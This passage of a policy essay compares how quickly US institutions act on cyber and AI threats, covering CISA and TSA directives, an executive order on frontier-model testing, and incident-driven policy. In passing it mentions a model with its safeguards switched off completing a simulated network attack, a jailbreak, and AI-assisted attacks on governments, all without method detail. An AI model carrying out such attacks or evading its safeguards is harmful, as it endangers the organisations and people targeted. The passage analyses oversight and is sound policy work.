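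The simulated network had no human defenders, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do to a real company. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026).

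The pace makes any fixed threshold a problem for American policy. Order 14409 tells agencies to "develop and maintain" their classified benchmark, so the drafters expected it to need updating. But if British testers need five months to build a hard test and a new model beats it the first time they use it, the NSA may have trouble keeping its benchmark ahead of the models.

The understanding that Sacks described in June, under which small updates to a model would not count, also looks riskier in this light. The institute tested two versions of Mythos Preview that would have looked like the same product to a customer, and the later one completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

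Restrictions on a single company's model also lose their value quickly. The AI Security Institute found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A decision that took as long as order 14028 would arrive at about the time a downloadable model could do what the restricted one did. If the decision took as long as the reporting law took to pass Congress, such a model would already have been available for months. The 30 days of testing in order 14409 take up between a seventh and a quarter of the 4-to-7-month gap, which is a fair argument for the shorter period that the industry wanted, provided that testers can finish in 30 days.

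### Powers that exist before the emergency

CISA issued an emergency directive on 13 December 2020, the day the SolarWinds hack was disclosed. It ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the affected software by noon the next day. Biden's executive order on the hack came 150 days later.

CISA could act within hours because Congress had already settled the hard questions of who decides and who must obey. Laws passed in 2014 and 2015 let Homeland Security give binding instructions to civilian agencies. The instructions don't go through a public comment period, and the agencies rarely sue because they work for the same president. Order 14409 also relied on this power.

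A few agencies have similar powers over private companies. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), for example, oversees pipeline security as well as airport security. On 27 May 2021, 20 days after the Colonial attack, it ordered the most important pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Example | Days after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
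| CISA emergency directive | Civilian federal agencies | Disconnecting SolarWinds software, December 2020 | 0 |
| Commerce export control letter | One named company | Fable and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 1 |
| CISA binding operational directive | Civilian federal agencies | Priorities for fixing flaws, June 2026 | 8 |
| TSA security directive | Pipeline operators | Incident reporting, May 2021 | 20 |
| Ordinary regulation under a new law | Companies in 16 sectors | Incident reporting after Colonial | More than 2,000, unfinished |

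CISA could act similarly on the government's own use of AI, for example by telling every civilian agency to switch off an AI agent that was leaking data. In 2017 Homeland Security used a binding directive to remove the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from civilian agencies. The directive gave agencies 90 days before removal had to begin and let Kaspersky respond in writing. The courts rejected the company's lawsuits. This slow process held up much better in court than the Pentagon's quick measures against Anthropic in 2026, though the evidence of a security risk also differed.

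No one in the executive branch has a comparable power over AI developers. An NSA finding that a model is a covered frontier model does not oblige its developer to do anything. The closest substitute, the export control letter, is based on a law about foreigners' access to technology. Order 14409 could not have created such a power without an act of Congress.

Congress could create a power to issue security directives for AI, like the one it gave TSA after the September 2001 attacks. A TSA directive lapses after 90 days unless a board drawn from several departments ratifies it. TSA acted first on pipeline security and corrected itself afterwards. Operators complained that its second pipeline directive, issued in July 2021, required technical methods that did not suit their equipment. A year later, TSA rewrote the requirements to specify results and let the companies choose the methods. No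 pipeline operator had to stop pumping because of the directive.

An equivalent for AI might let one official order a developer to withhold a model for 30 days while others review the decision. A power that officials use only in emergencies would slow American companies less than routine testing, which weakens the usual objection that it would hold them back. The objection that a president could use it against companies he dislikes is harder to answer, given the California ruling on the Pentagon and Anthropic. A review board drawn from the same president's Cabinet would be a weak safeguard. Judges would be a stronger one, though they took six months in February's case.

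### Whether major incidents set the pace

Many long-time observers of cybersecurity policy would say that these institutional factors matter less than the next disaster. In their view, little happens until there is a spectacular hack, and then officials find ways around every obstacle. If they are right, clearance rules and turf fights matter only between incidents, and AI policy will speed up after the first really damaging AI attack, however the government is organised.

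The five cases give this view some support. The slowest decision, Directive 63, was not prompted by a cyberattack. The Cybersecurity Act failed in a year when officials could only warn about a disaster, and two years later the Senate passed narrower cybersecurity bills without much trouble. Only the two cases that started with a major attack on American targets led to binding requirements. The other three ended with voluntary schemes, including order 14409, which was prompted by a company's warning about what its model might do.

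In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that earthquakes produced more policy than hurricanes because a community of scientists and engineers was already pushing for specific measures and could use each earthquake to promote them. Executive Order 14028 fits this pattern well. Biden could sign it within five days of the Colonial Pipeline attack because his staff had already spent months writing it for another reason.

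The Colonial attack also allows a fairer test, because the same incident led to several measures. TSA's directive took 20 days, the law took 312, and the rule under that law was still unfinished after 2,014. If incidents alone set the pace, these measures should have moved at similar speeds. Legal form explains the gaps much better. TSA already had the power to issue its directive, while Congress had to pass a bill through both chambers and CISA had to consult thousands of organisations about a rule.

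CISA missed its 2025 deadline for the rule even after two more incidents of the kind the reporting law was meant to cover. In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, left pharmacies and hospitals across the country unable to bill for weeks. Later that year, officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

The AI cases also fit the theory poorly. Trump signed the quickest of the five decisions without any victims to cite, and the Fable jailbreak in June brought a faster and stricter response than the break-in at Hugging Face in July. A defender of the theory could answer that the Hugging Face incident was too small, since no pipeline closed and the public hardly noticed. That may be right, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because any incident that changes nothing can be called too small afterwards.

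Incidents seem to determine when presidents and Congress start to care, and perhaps whether they are willing to impose binding rules. How long action then takes depends mostly on which tool they choose and whether someone has already drafted a text. Attacks on governments outside the United States may be the next test. Separate AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post, and none of the American measures announced by early December was a response to them.
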